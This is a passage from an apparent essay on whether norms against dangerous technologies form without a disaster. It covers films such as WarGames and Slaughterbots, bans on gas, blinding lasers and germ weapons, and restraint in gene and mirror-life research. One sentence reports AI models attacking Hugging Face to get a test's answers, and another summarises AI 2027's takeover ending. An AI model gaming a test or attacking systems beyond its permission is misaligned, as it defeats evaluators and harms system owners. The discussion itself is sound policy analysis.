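There is little evidence that the film changed what Reagan did. Overpeck finds no immediate effect on foreign policy, and Reagan went ahead with placing new missiles in Europe. His tone towards the Soviet Union softened in January 1984, but by then the airliner had also been shot down and the Soviet military had nearly mistaken a NATO exercise for an attack. Reagan already disliked nuclear weapons before he saw the film. In November 1981 he had proposed that both sides give up their intermediate-range missiles in Europe, and in 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing that class of weapon.

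The best-known evidence for the film's influence on that treaty is a telegram Reagan supposedly sent to the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, saying that his movie had played a part. Powell repeats the story from another historian, but Meyer said in 2010 that the telegram was a myth.

### WarGames and the 1984 directive

Four months before he watched *The Day After*, Reagan saw *WarGames*, in which a teenager dials into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. The journalist Fred Kaplan writes in *Dark Territory* (2016) that a few days later, at a White House meeting with generals and members of Congress, Reagan described the plot and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In September 1984, fifteen months after the film's release, Reagan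 signed a directive on the security of government computers and telecommunications.

*WarGames* is a better case than *The Day After*, because a plausible chain of events links the film to a policy. Reagan's biographer Lou Cannon reported that Reagan had told lawmakers the plot. But Reagan's directive on computer security does not mention the film. It warns of foreign governments, terrorists and criminals getting into American systems, a danger that officials had known about for years. It also replaced a policy on protecting telecommunications that President Carter had approved in 1977. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had written about the weakness of networked computers in 1967, and the film's writers had consulted him. Reagan therefore seems to have received, through the film, an expert's warning that he had not heard from his own experts. Nobody can tell whether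 he would have issued the directive without it.

The evidence from Congress is more direct. In the summer of 1983, investigators caught a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. That September, a House subcommittee watched a clip from *WarGames* at a hearing on the case. The next year, a House report on a computer crime bill called the film a realistic picture of how a personal computer could dial into other machines. So legislators used the film to understand the problem, though by then they also had a real case to consider.

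In *WarGames*, the danger comes both from the teenager and from the military's decision to let a computer take over launching missiles. The directive and the computer crime bill dealt only with intruders. So a film can get a government's attention, but the government may learn only some of the film's lessons.

### Killer robots in films and in surveys

Campaigners against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of borrowing fears from the *Terminator* films. In a study published in 2018, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction affects people's views on these weapons. They describe the study on Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which science-fiction films and series they had seen from a list. A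 random half answered the film questions first, so that they would have science fiction in mind when they gave their views on the weapons.

Neither the films nor the phrase "killer robots" significantly changed opinion across the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than others, and more so if they were asked about films first. This suggests that science fiction influences its fans, though people who fear machines may also be drawn to films about them. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their opposition in their own words. In an earlier survey, Carpenter also found that the "killer robots" label did not change opinion, although it seemed to affect media coverage of the campaign.

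Later research does not show that science fiction generally turns people against technology. Paul Brewer and colleagues reported in 2022 that Americans who consumed more of it tended to be more supportive of AI, perhaps because fiction also makes machines seem exciting. But fiction can affect other political attitudes. In experiments that Calvert Jones and Celia Paris published in 2018, people who read or watched dystopian stories such as *The Hunger Games* became more likely to think that radical political action, including violence, could be justified. Unlike *The Day After*, which shows people dying, those stories show people overthrowing a government, and it may matter whether a story suggests something its audience could do.

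*Slaughterbots*, a short film that Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute released in November 2017, was meant to look more realistic than science fiction. It opens with a salesman demonstrating a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Unidentified attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students, and the film ends with an appeal for a ban on such weapons. It made an abstract worry about "autonomy" easy to picture. Campaigners showed it at a United Nations meeting in Geneva, and millions watched it online.

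The short film Slaughterbots was popular, but that does not show it changed anyone's mind, and there seems to be no published experiment comparing people who saw it with people who did not. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who writes about autonomous weapons, complained in 2017 that the film was misleading. He thought governments were unlikely to mass-produce such drones for use against civilians and that people would find defences against them. Stuart Russell and his colleagues replied that the drones required only modest improvements to existing technology. The film was specific enough for Scharre to examine how the drones were supposed to work, who would make them and what would stop them, so it provoked an argument that a vague warning would not have.

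### AI 2027 and stories about extinction

The best-known scenario about superintelligence is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how an American company's AI systems automate AI research while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. It has two endings. In one, the race continues and the AI kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down and humans keep control, though only a few of them hold the power. Sherman and Cialdini found with their invented disease that dangers can seem less likely when people struggle to imagine them. *AI 2027* addresses this problem by describing the steps that could lead to disaster.

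Vice President J. D. Vance said in an interview the following month that he had read it. Asked whether the United States might pause if AI got out of hand, he said he did not know, and worried that China would carry on. In July the administration published its AI plan, titled *Winning the Race*. We know only that the scenario reached someone near the top of the American government. Like Reagan, Vance seems to have taken the danger seriously and still come back to the need to stay ahead of a rival, although one of the scenario's endings was written to show where that leads.

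Some critics of such stories worry instead that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, they showed participants headlines about catastrophic risks, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms. Participants worried more about present harms throughout. This is good evidence against the idea that concern about one danger must reduce concern about another, at least in people's answers to a survey. Politicians have limited time and might still neglect one problem for the other.

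Findings about headlines may also not apply to stories. To find out what a scenario adds, researchers would need to randomly assign people to read *AI 2027*, a dry summary of its argument or something unrelated, and question them again months later. No such experiment seems to have appeared by late 2026, so the case for AI fiction still depends mainly on films about other dangers.

### "It's only a movie"

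Fiction can also make a real danger easier to dismiss. Technology Liberation Front's *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (2022) complains that recent science fiction is full of dread and asks how this affects attitudes towards innovation. Someone who shares that view could dismiss any warning about AI as a film plot. Engagious evidently expected this reaction in August 2026, when it revised its script to admit that the dangers sounded like science fiction.

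Films may also give people the wrong picture of dangerous AI. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru says that pop culture has "huge power to shape peoples’ thinking". The *Terminator* films show a machine that hates humans and looks like one. The models that attacked Hugging Face had no body and no evident malice, and were trying to get the answers to a test. Anyone expecting something like the Terminator would have seen nothing to worry about. Alan Woodward's comment that the system had not run amok is true in the films' sense of the phrase, but not very reassuring.

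Defenders of fiction reply that people will compare AI with something, and real examples are scarce. Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, argues that when events are rare, people look to fiction as readily as to fact, and cites research suggesting that they process the two in much the same way. On this view, a familiar story can help people understand a later real event even if it changes nobody's mind at first. If so, fiction could help campaigners who doubt that the public would recognise a warning shot.

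*The China Syndrome*, a thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant and a company that tries to hide it, is the usual example. It opened on 16 March 1979. One character says that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. Twelve days later, the reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. Overpeck writes that the film became part of the protests that followed, so it certainly affected how some people talked about the accident. But its effect is impossible to measure, because almost nobody had time to ask people about nuclear power between the film's release and the accident. The film may have helped viewers understand what was happening inside the plant, or led them to expect something far worse than what happened.

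The *WarGames* hearing better supports the reply, because the film was roughly right about how someone could break into a computer and the legislators had a real break-in to compare it with. Researchers could test AI fiction against a real incident too. They could record now who has read *AI 2027* or seen *Slaughterbots*, then check after the next serious incident whether those people understood it sooner or more accurately than others with similar politics and interest in technology.

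## Weapons banned without a remembered disaster

Governments have several times banned a weapon before any army had used it on a large scale, as they did with gas shells in 1899, germ weapons in 1925 and blinding lasers in 1995. The gas ban collapsed in the First World War, and the Soviet Union secretly broke a later treaty on germ weapons, but the ban on blinding lasers has held.

### Poison gas

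In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague agreed to forbid shells filled with poison gas, which nobody had yet made. The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* (text from the International Committee of the Red Cross) covered only projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread harmful gas. It applied only in wars between countries that had joined it, and lapsed if a country that had not joined entered the war. Price and Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* that delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not think it mattered much.

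In April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. The declaration covered projectiles, not cylinders, so they had arguably kept to its letter. Germany also argued that gas was no crueller than blowing men apart with howitzers. The other main armies soon used it too, and by 1918 it had killed about 90,000 people. Governments banned it again in the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

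Richard Price, a political scientist who wrote a history of the chemical weapons taboo, thinks the failed ban of 1899 was essential to the second ban. The more obvious explanation is the memory of the trenches. Men came home with damaged lungs and eyes, Wilfred Owen wrote a poem about a soldier choking to death on gas, and John Singer Sargent painted a line of blinded men.

Price and Tannenwald trace the fear of gas weapons partly to lobbying in the early 1920s. American and British chemical companies wanted tariffs, and the armies' gas departments wanted to avoid being closed, so both exaggerated what gas could do in a future war. Campaigners against gas spread the same fears. The resulting scare was out of proportion to the danger, since soldiers can protect themselves against gas better than against most modern weapons.

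The scare put gas on the agenda of a naval conference in Washington in 1921. A subcommittee of experts unanimously advised governments to treat gas like other weapons and forbid its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, proposed a complete ban instead. The delegates agreed, partly because it seemed to commit them to nothing new. The Hague declaration of 1899 had already outlawed gas shells, and the peace treaty with Germany had repeated the prohibition. The Washington treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol. Price and Tannenwald doubt that governments would have accepted either agreement without the Hague declaration.

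Neither the gas war nor the earlier rule against gas is enough to explain the ban on its own. Gas caused only about 1% of the war's military deaths, and nobody banned the artillery and machine guns that caused most of the rest. Horror at the trenches therefore doesn't explain why governments singled out gas, but the existing rule helps explain it. Still, lobbyists could hardly have frightened people so easily without the gas war, and perhaps nobody would have revived the rule without that scare. Gas is therefore not a clean counterexample to the argument that norms need a disaster. It does suggest that even a weak ban can be worth having beforehand, because governments can more easily restate an existing rule after a disaster than create a new one.

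The ban of 1899 showed little beyond public commitment, one of the four signs of a formed norm. The best evidence of sacrifice for the later norm against gas comes from the Pacific in the Second World War, where the United States did not use gas on Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels. American tests had suggested that gas would work, and Japan was in no position to retaliate. In Europe, fear of retaliation explains the restraint better than the norm does. According to research that Allison and colleagues cite, this fear was Hitler's main reason for not starting large-scale gas warfare.

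Governments that used gas have usually hidden it or made excuses. Italy, which used it in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, argued that Ethiopians had not shown themselves worthy of the rank of a civilised nation. Iraq did not admit using it against Iran until the last year of their 1980s war, and then claimed self-defence. Price (2013), in *taboo or not taboo 2*, noted that both sides in Syria's civil war denied using it, and thought the outcry was strengthening the taboo. That was too hopeful about how governments would behave, since Syrian forces kept using gas after their government joined the treaty against it. Still, as Price argues in BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, governments that refuse to admit using gas help confirm that using it is abnormal.

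People also came to take the rule more for granted. In the 1920s the American senator David Reed could argue openly that gas was kinder than bayonets and shrapnel, an argument Iraq never tried. But some of the support may be shallow. Allison and colleagues cite a 2022 study which found that many people who claim to believe in the chemical taboo are insincere.

### Blinding lasers

By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and several were working on lasers that could damage an enemy's eyes. Sweden had first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Sweden tried again with Switzerland in 1986, but most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) describes how the ICRC, where Doswald-Beck was a senior lawyer, helped change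 their minds.

The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Opponents of a ban on blinding lasers argued that it was better to blind a soldier than to kill him, so the experts compared blindness with other war wounds and examined its psychological effects. In 1994 the ICRC turned their findings into an eight-page brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?* Blinding lasers had no famous victims, and the cover instead showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* calls the use of such photographs particularly effective, although Human Rights Watch had campaigned for the ban and was citing it as a model for another ban. Associations of doctors, blind people and veterans also joined the campaign.

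At a preparatory meeting in January 1995, the United States was the only country to oppose having any treaty on blinding lasers. That spring Norinco, a Chinese company, offered a portable laser at an arms fair, with a leaflet advertising its ability to injure the eyes of enemy soldiers. Doswald-Beck thinks this helped the campaign, because it showed governments that the weapons were real and would spread. In May Human Rights Watch published details of American laser programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to Secretary of Defense William Perry. On 1 September Perry announced that the United States would not use lasers designed to blind people permanently and would support a treaty. Governments adopted the ban six weeks later as a protocol to a convention on inhumane weapons.

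A sales leaflet had therefore had some of the effect that the argument says only a disaster can have. Laser weapons may already have injured people. In *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, Ratnasabapathy (1995) describes an American soldier in the 1991 Gulf War who saw a flash from an Iraqi bunker through his rangefinder and instantly went blind in the eye he was using. American military intelligence thought it highly probable that lasers had also injured eyes in the Iran-Iraq War. But few people had heard of these cases, so they were hardly a remembered disaster.

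The same conference is evidence that visible suffering is not what moves governments. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, its two main tasks were to strengthen the rules on landmines and to consider a treaty on lasers, and it completed only the work on lasers. Landmines were killing and maiming thousands of civilians a year, but armies had been laying them for decades and considered them indispensable, whereas they had hardly any blinding lasers to give up. Governments did not agree on a treaty against anti-personnel mines until 1997, after campaigners had left the UN talks and started their own.

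Sources disagree about how much armies wanted blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) reports an estimate that the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons without fully fielding one, and concludes that they would be of little use in a major war. Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, says they had considerable military use. Supporters of bans have a reason to make either claim, because a useless weapon is easier to give up, but banning a useful one sets a better precedent for other bans.

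The American army was at least somewhat interested in laser weapons. The day before Perry's announcement, it ordered 50 prototypes of a rifle-mounted laser, the first step towards buying about 2,500. Five weeks later the Pentagon stopped the programme. This was a real but small sacrifice, because the protocol allowed armies to keep lasers for measuring distances, guiding weapons and attacking optical equipment, even if these sometimes blinded people by accident. The protocol prohibits using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind the naked eye permanently, but not making them, because some governments thought a production ban would require inspections.

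The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons came into force in July 1998. The ICRC called it the first ban on an undeployed weapon since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), though this claim leaves out the 1899 ban on gas shells. The protocol had 109 members by April 2018, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), Crootof calls it by far the most successful ban on a new weapon, because no member had broken it and no country had used such lasers in war.

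There has been no clear breach, so there have been few excuses to examine. In 2023 the Philippines accused the Chinese coast guard of temporarily blinding sailors with a laser, and China replied that its crew had used a harmless hand-held device. The protocol covers only permanent blindness, so China may not have had it in mind, even though the reply looks like an excuse. Hardly anyone now argues for blinding lasers, perhaps because people take the norm for granted or perhaps because they have had no reason to think about it.

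### Biological weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 also prohibited "bacteriological" warfare, at Poland's suggestion. German agents had infected horses and mules during the First World War, but no army had tried to start an epidemic. Japan later did so during its war in China. Its secret Unit 731 killed at least 3,000 prisoners in experiments, and Japanese aircraft dropped fleas carrying plague on Chinese cities. Estimates of total deaths range from thousands to hundreds of thousands.

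This could have been a defining catastrophe, but for decades few people outside China knew about it. The United States gave the unit's leaders immunity in return for their data. When the Soviet Union tried some of the unit's members in 1949, Western governments dismissed the trial as propaganda. Historians made the main facts widely known in the West only in the 1980s, after governments had negotiated a stronger treaty. Memory of the disaster can therefore have done little to produce that treaty.

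The stronger treaty came about more because of President Nixon, who renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and had the American stockpile destroyed. Scientists such as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had argued that germs were slow and unpredictable, and that developing them would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. An accident also contributed by increasing criticism of chemical and biological weapons. In March 1968, about 6,000 sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah after a nerve gas test.

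Low military value is only part of the explanation. American trials in the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that biological weapons could work over large areas. But governments found biological weapons easier to give up than chemical ones. Britain proposed dealing with the two separately because agreement on chemical weapons looked unlikely. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The equivalent treaty on chemical weapons followed in 1993.

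The convention had no inspection system. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments responsible for looking after the treaty, secretly expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people to work on weapons made from smallpox, plague and anthrax. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

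The norm against using biological weapons is strong by the four signs. Nearly every country has accepted it, the United States gave up a working arsenal, the Soviet government lied about its program rather than defend it, and no government now argues that germ warfare is legitimate. The norm against making the weapons is weaker, because a laboratory is easier to hide from other countries than an attack. This is a problem for norms against building superintelligence or letting AI systems improve themselves without oversight, since both would forbid a kind of research.

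### What stood in for a disaster

All three bans relied on grafting, which means winning acceptance for a new norm by presenting it as a case of an old one. *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899*, an entry in the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, describes the gas declaration as an application of customary rules against poison and unnecessary suffering. Campaigners against blinding lasers also appealed to the rule against unnecessary suffering, and diplomats added germ weapons to a protocol about gas.

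Extending an old rule to a new weapon can fail, as it did with submarines. By long custom, a warship had to get a merchant crew to safety before sinking their ship. The Washington treaty of 1922, which also banned gas, was meant to hold submarines to that custom. Less than seven years earlier, a German submarine had sunk the liner *Lusitania* and killed nearly 1,200 people. But navies thought they needed submarines, which lost their main advantage if they surfaced to give a warning. In the Second World War, both sides sank merchant ships without warning, despite the old rule and the memory of the *Lusitania*.

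The harm was also easy to picture, which helped. Everyone has struggled for breath, been ill or walked through a dark room, so campaigners could explain gas, germs or blindness without pointing to a real attack. But people can imagine being burned just as easily, and in 1972 a photograph of a Vietnamese girl burned by napalm appeared around the world. Governments have still not banned incendiary weapons, and a 1980 protocol only restricts their use where civilians are at risk. Horror seems to lead to a ban only when combined with something else, such as armies being able to manage without the weapon.

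Clear lines helped too, even when they were not very logical. Hughes's complete ban on gas was simpler than the experts' proposal to protect cities. Crootof points out that the laser protocol allows a laser that kills a soldier but not one meant to blind him permanently, which is morally strange but easy to follow. The Biological Weapons Convention is harder to apply because it allows work with dangerous germs for protective or peaceful purposes, and much of the equipment is the same as for weapons work. Soviet scientists used permitted research as cover for making weapons. Yet the norm against using germs as weapons has survived, possibly because it is much clearer when someone has used them.

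### Weapons that nobody wanted

These cases may give too hopeful a picture, because the weapons that armies want least are the easiest to ban. Crootof combines two historical studies into a list of traits that make a ban more likely to succeed. They include the weapon being ineffective, other weapons being able to do the same job, and armed forces not having adopted it yet. Blinding lasers had many of the listed traits. In 2015 Crootof thought that autonomous weapons had only one, a public campaign against them. Bans on effective weapons have a poor record. In 1139, for example, a church council forbade Christians to use crossbows against one another, but they continued to do so.

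The conference of 1899 offers a fairer test, because its delegates adopted three bans without knowing which weapons would turn out to matter. Putney's *Declarations Of The Peace Conference At The Hague* lists bans on gas shells, on bullets that expand in the body and, for five years only, on bombs dropped from balloons. Armies could manage with ordinary bullets, and the ban on expanding ones has largely held on the battlefield. By 1907 aircraft looked much more promising, and France, Germany, Japan and Russia declined to renew the ban on dropping bombs from the air. Bombing later killed far more people than gas. Of the three weapons, only gas had both real military appeal and a lasting norm against it, and that norm drew on the experience of a gas war.

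Price and Tannenwald reply that a weapon's usefulness depends partly on the norm. By the Second World War, gas was harder to use partly because its bad reputation had kept armies from treating it as a standard weapon, which left them poorly prepared to use it. An early norm against a technology might likewise discourage people from investing in it and coming to depend on it. Price and Tannenwald concede that they did not study cases in which no taboo formed, so they cannot say how often this happens.

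The ban on blinding lasers, like the ozone treaty, shows that a disaster is not always necessary, but it does not show that governments would give up something valuable without one. Frontier AI is more like the aircraft of 1907 than the laser rifles of 1995, because governments and companies expect it to become far more useful and are already competing to build it.

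## Research restrained before any accident

Scientists have several times held back from research that looked dangerous before it had hurt anyone. They gave up more than armies did in giving up blinding lasers, because the work was their own and promised medicines, healthy children or a cooler planet. These cases also more closely resemble the hardest part of the AI problem, restraining research.

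### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and when other biologists asked what would happen if the bacteria got out, Berg postponed the experiment. Within two years scientists had a much easier way to join DNA, and the National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to look into the dangers.

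Berg gathered a small group at MIT in April 1974. According to Time's *Doomsday*, they asked all researchers to stop the experiments they thought most dangerous, those using animal tumour viruses or potentially making bacteria more poisonous or drug-resistant. Berg and ten colleagues published the request that July in a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed".

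About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume the research. They agreed that a few experiments should wait and that most could go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, turned this agreement into guidelines for every laboratory it funded.

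No harm appeared. NIH scientists tested one of the feared combinations, a mouse tumour virus inside gut bacteria, and found it far less infectious than the virus alone. NIH loosened the guidelines at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no federal approval. Regulators approved human insulin from engineered bacteria in 1982.

The four signs of a formed norm are public commitment, sacrifice, condemnation or excuses after a breach, and people taking the rule for granted. The first three are easy to find here. The scientists committed to restraint in print and gave up seven months of work in the fastest-moving field in biology. In 1977, after it emerged that a team in San Francisco had used a piece of bacterial DNA before NIH had certified it, the researchers told a Senate hearing that they had misunderstood the rules and had destroyed the material. Evidence of the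 fourth sign is mixed, because biologists now take it for granted that a committee reviews risky experiments, but hardly anyone remembers that some of these were once forbidden.

"Universally observed" can only refer to scientists who worked in the open. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme was starting to use genetic engineering at about the same time, and nobody outside the programme could check what it did.

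Nobody was hurt under Asilomar's strict rules, but nobody was hurt after NIH relaxed them either, so the experiments were probably safe all along and the rules prevented few accidents, if any. James Watson, who had signed the letter, soon decided that the alarm had been foolish. But in 1974 nobody, including Watson, knew whether the experiments were safe. The scientists stopped, worked out how to learn more safely, and eased off as the evidence came in, which would have been the right response if the danger had been real. They were lucky that it wasn't, because the norm never had to hold for long against people who stood to gain by breaking it.

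Their method also relied on mistakes having small consequences. If *n* experiments pass without harm, and the chance of harm is the same each time, researchers can be 95 percent confident that the chance is below roughly 3/*n*. A thousand harmless experiments therefore rule out a risk much above 3 in 1,000. That is reassuring if the worst outcome is a sick technician, but not if the effects of a single failure could spread around the world.

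### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that a child and the child's descendants inherit the change. Before anyone had tried it, the norm against it had an absolute version and a conditional one. A 1997 Council of Europe treaty prohibited it outright. UN News (2015) quotes a UNESCO committee that opposed any changes passed on to descendants, because they would jeopardise human dignity and "renew eugenics". Scientists from several countries took the conditional position at a summit in Washington in December 2015, where they called it irresponsible to proceed until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed to it.

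In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, including more than a hundred in China within a day or so. A Chinese court found that he and two colleagues had forged ethical approval, and in December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan. China then made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. He Jiankui had defended the experiment as a kindness to families with HIV and said he was proud of it. But he had hidden the work and forged the approval, which suggests he knew others would think it wrong.

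The breach also exposed the weakness of a norm that depends on scientists being willing to report one another. Several American scientists had known or suspected what he was doing, and some had advised against it, but none of them stopped it or told the public.

Judged by the first three signs, this norm was fairly strong by 2020, and it had formed without a disaster, since the girls were reportedly healthy. Following it required only a modest sacrifice, because most couples who carry a genetic disease can already have a healthy child by testing their embryos and choosing one without it.

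The fourth sign has reversed. In 2025 the American company Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. Three professional bodies for gene and cell therapy responded to such ventures by calling for a ten-year moratorium. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that researchers have edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company that is testing its technique on cells and hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

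Unlike He Jiankui, who defied the norm, these companies accept its conditional version and are trying to meet the condition by proving that the technique is safe. If they succeed, only the absolute version will stand in their way, and scientists have always supported that version less. This matters to anyone who wants a lasting norm on AI, because more people will sign a call to wait until a technology is safe than a call never to use it, but investors can see from the first what they have to demonstrate.

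### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same set. Mirror life would be built from the opposite set. It doesn't exist yet, and Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that it is perhaps ten to thirty years away.

In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, totalling nearly $4 million, for work towards mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Five years later *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala et al., 2024), a paper in *Science* by 38 researchers, warned that mirror bacteria might evade the defences of people, animals and plants and spread unchecked. It concluded that nobody should make such bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Several of the researchers had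 previously held making mirror bacteria as a long-term goal, according to JCVI, the American genomics institute where some of them work.

That is better evidence of a norm than most public statements, because these people gave up something they had wanted to do. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have since confirmed they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life. The National Academies in Washington held a workshop, and the World Health Organization published questions and answers in February 2026. A newsletter, *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), adds that the British government has committed to working on the risk. It also reports a joint statement from an American and a Chinese arms control organisation that "such organisms should never be created".

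The firmest step so far came on 20 July 2026, when the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for experiments that make germs more dangerous. A footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms. This is another example of grafting, because officials had argued about such experiments on ordinary viruses for over a decade and then put mirror life in the same category. Researchers who fail to recognise and report forbidden work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

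The policy has large gaps. It does not bind privately funded laboratories, and the government concedes that stopping them would take a new law. Agencies had until mid-January 2027 to write their detailed rules. The policy also bars federal money for life-science research in "countries of concern", which in practice include China. By contrast, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) argues that the United States should share risk assessments and collaborate openly with Chinese scientists, because secrecy would not work and suspicion could start a race.

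Kalra and colleagues also explain why the Asilomar method of starting carefully and relaxing restrictions as evidence comes in would fail here. The first successful experiment might also be the point at which containing the organism became impossible, and they do not expect reliable warning signs. If they are right, a norm against mirror life is useful only if it forms before any disaster, and people who think norms need disasters would have to conclude that this one is hopeless.

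The norm against making mirror life is young but has strong support among experts so far. John Glass, a synthetic biologist quoted in Ireland (2026), *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, says that "pretty much everyone agrees". Nobody has breached the norm yet, so it is untested, and there is less agreement beyond the experts who have studied the question. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’* describes a survey of professionals who would carry out or regulate this kind of research. Only 27 percent wanted to prohibit research explicitly aimed at making mirror organisms, while 31 percent opposed a prohibition and 42 percent were unsure. But 80 percent thought governments should already be considering regulation.

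Disagreement about which research to restrain may be the bigger problem. Chemists want to make mirror-image molecules for medicines, and some of the same methods could help to make a mirror-image organism. The *Science* article suggests that no one is now trying to make mirror bacteria, whereas WHO (2026) writes that scientists have begun early work towards them. Both could be true, depending on what counts as work towards mirror bacteria. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes starting with what people already agree on, through a code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders not to create the bacteria, and regulating the underlying technologies later.

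### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting a little more sunlight into space, usually with fine particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. Critics fear it would disturb rainfall, give governments a reason to keep burning fossil fuels, and cause sudden warming if it stopped abruptly. Volcanoes have briefly cooled the Earth in a similar way, so there is little doubt that it would lower temperatures.

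Opponents have stopped several experiments that could not have done any of this. British researchers cancelled a plan to spray water from a balloon in 2012, after public outcry and a patent dispute. In 2021 a Harvard team cancelled a balloon flight in northern Sweden because the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people there, objected. The flight would have tested equipment without releasing any particles. Harvard ended the project in 2024. In June 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, stopped researchers from spraying sea salt off the deck of an old aircraft carrier, although its own consultants had found no significant risk to health.

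In 2022, a group of academics began campaigning for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, under which governments would rule out deployment, outdoor experiments, patents and public funding. Mexico's government announced a ban in January 2023 after an American start-up launched balloons carrying sulphur dioxide from its territory. Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana have since passed laws against solar geoengineering.

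Those state laws are awkward evidence because many of their supporters believe that aircraft already secretly spray chemicals over the public, and so think they are stopping a harm that has begun. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* argues against state and federal bans, which prevent researchers from learning what the techniques would do, including what is wrong with them. Belief in an imaginary disaster can therefore lead people to pass a ban before any real one, but they are unlikely to ban the right thing.

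By the four signs, this is not yet a norm against solar geoengineering. Some of the researchers it would bind reject it. Researchers gave up little by cancelling experiments, and in some cases others forced them to. The start-up in Mexico made no excuses and went on selling "cooling credits" in the United States. Nobody takes the rule for granted. In 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to research that included small outdoor experiments, and Stardust Solutions, a private company, raised $60 million.

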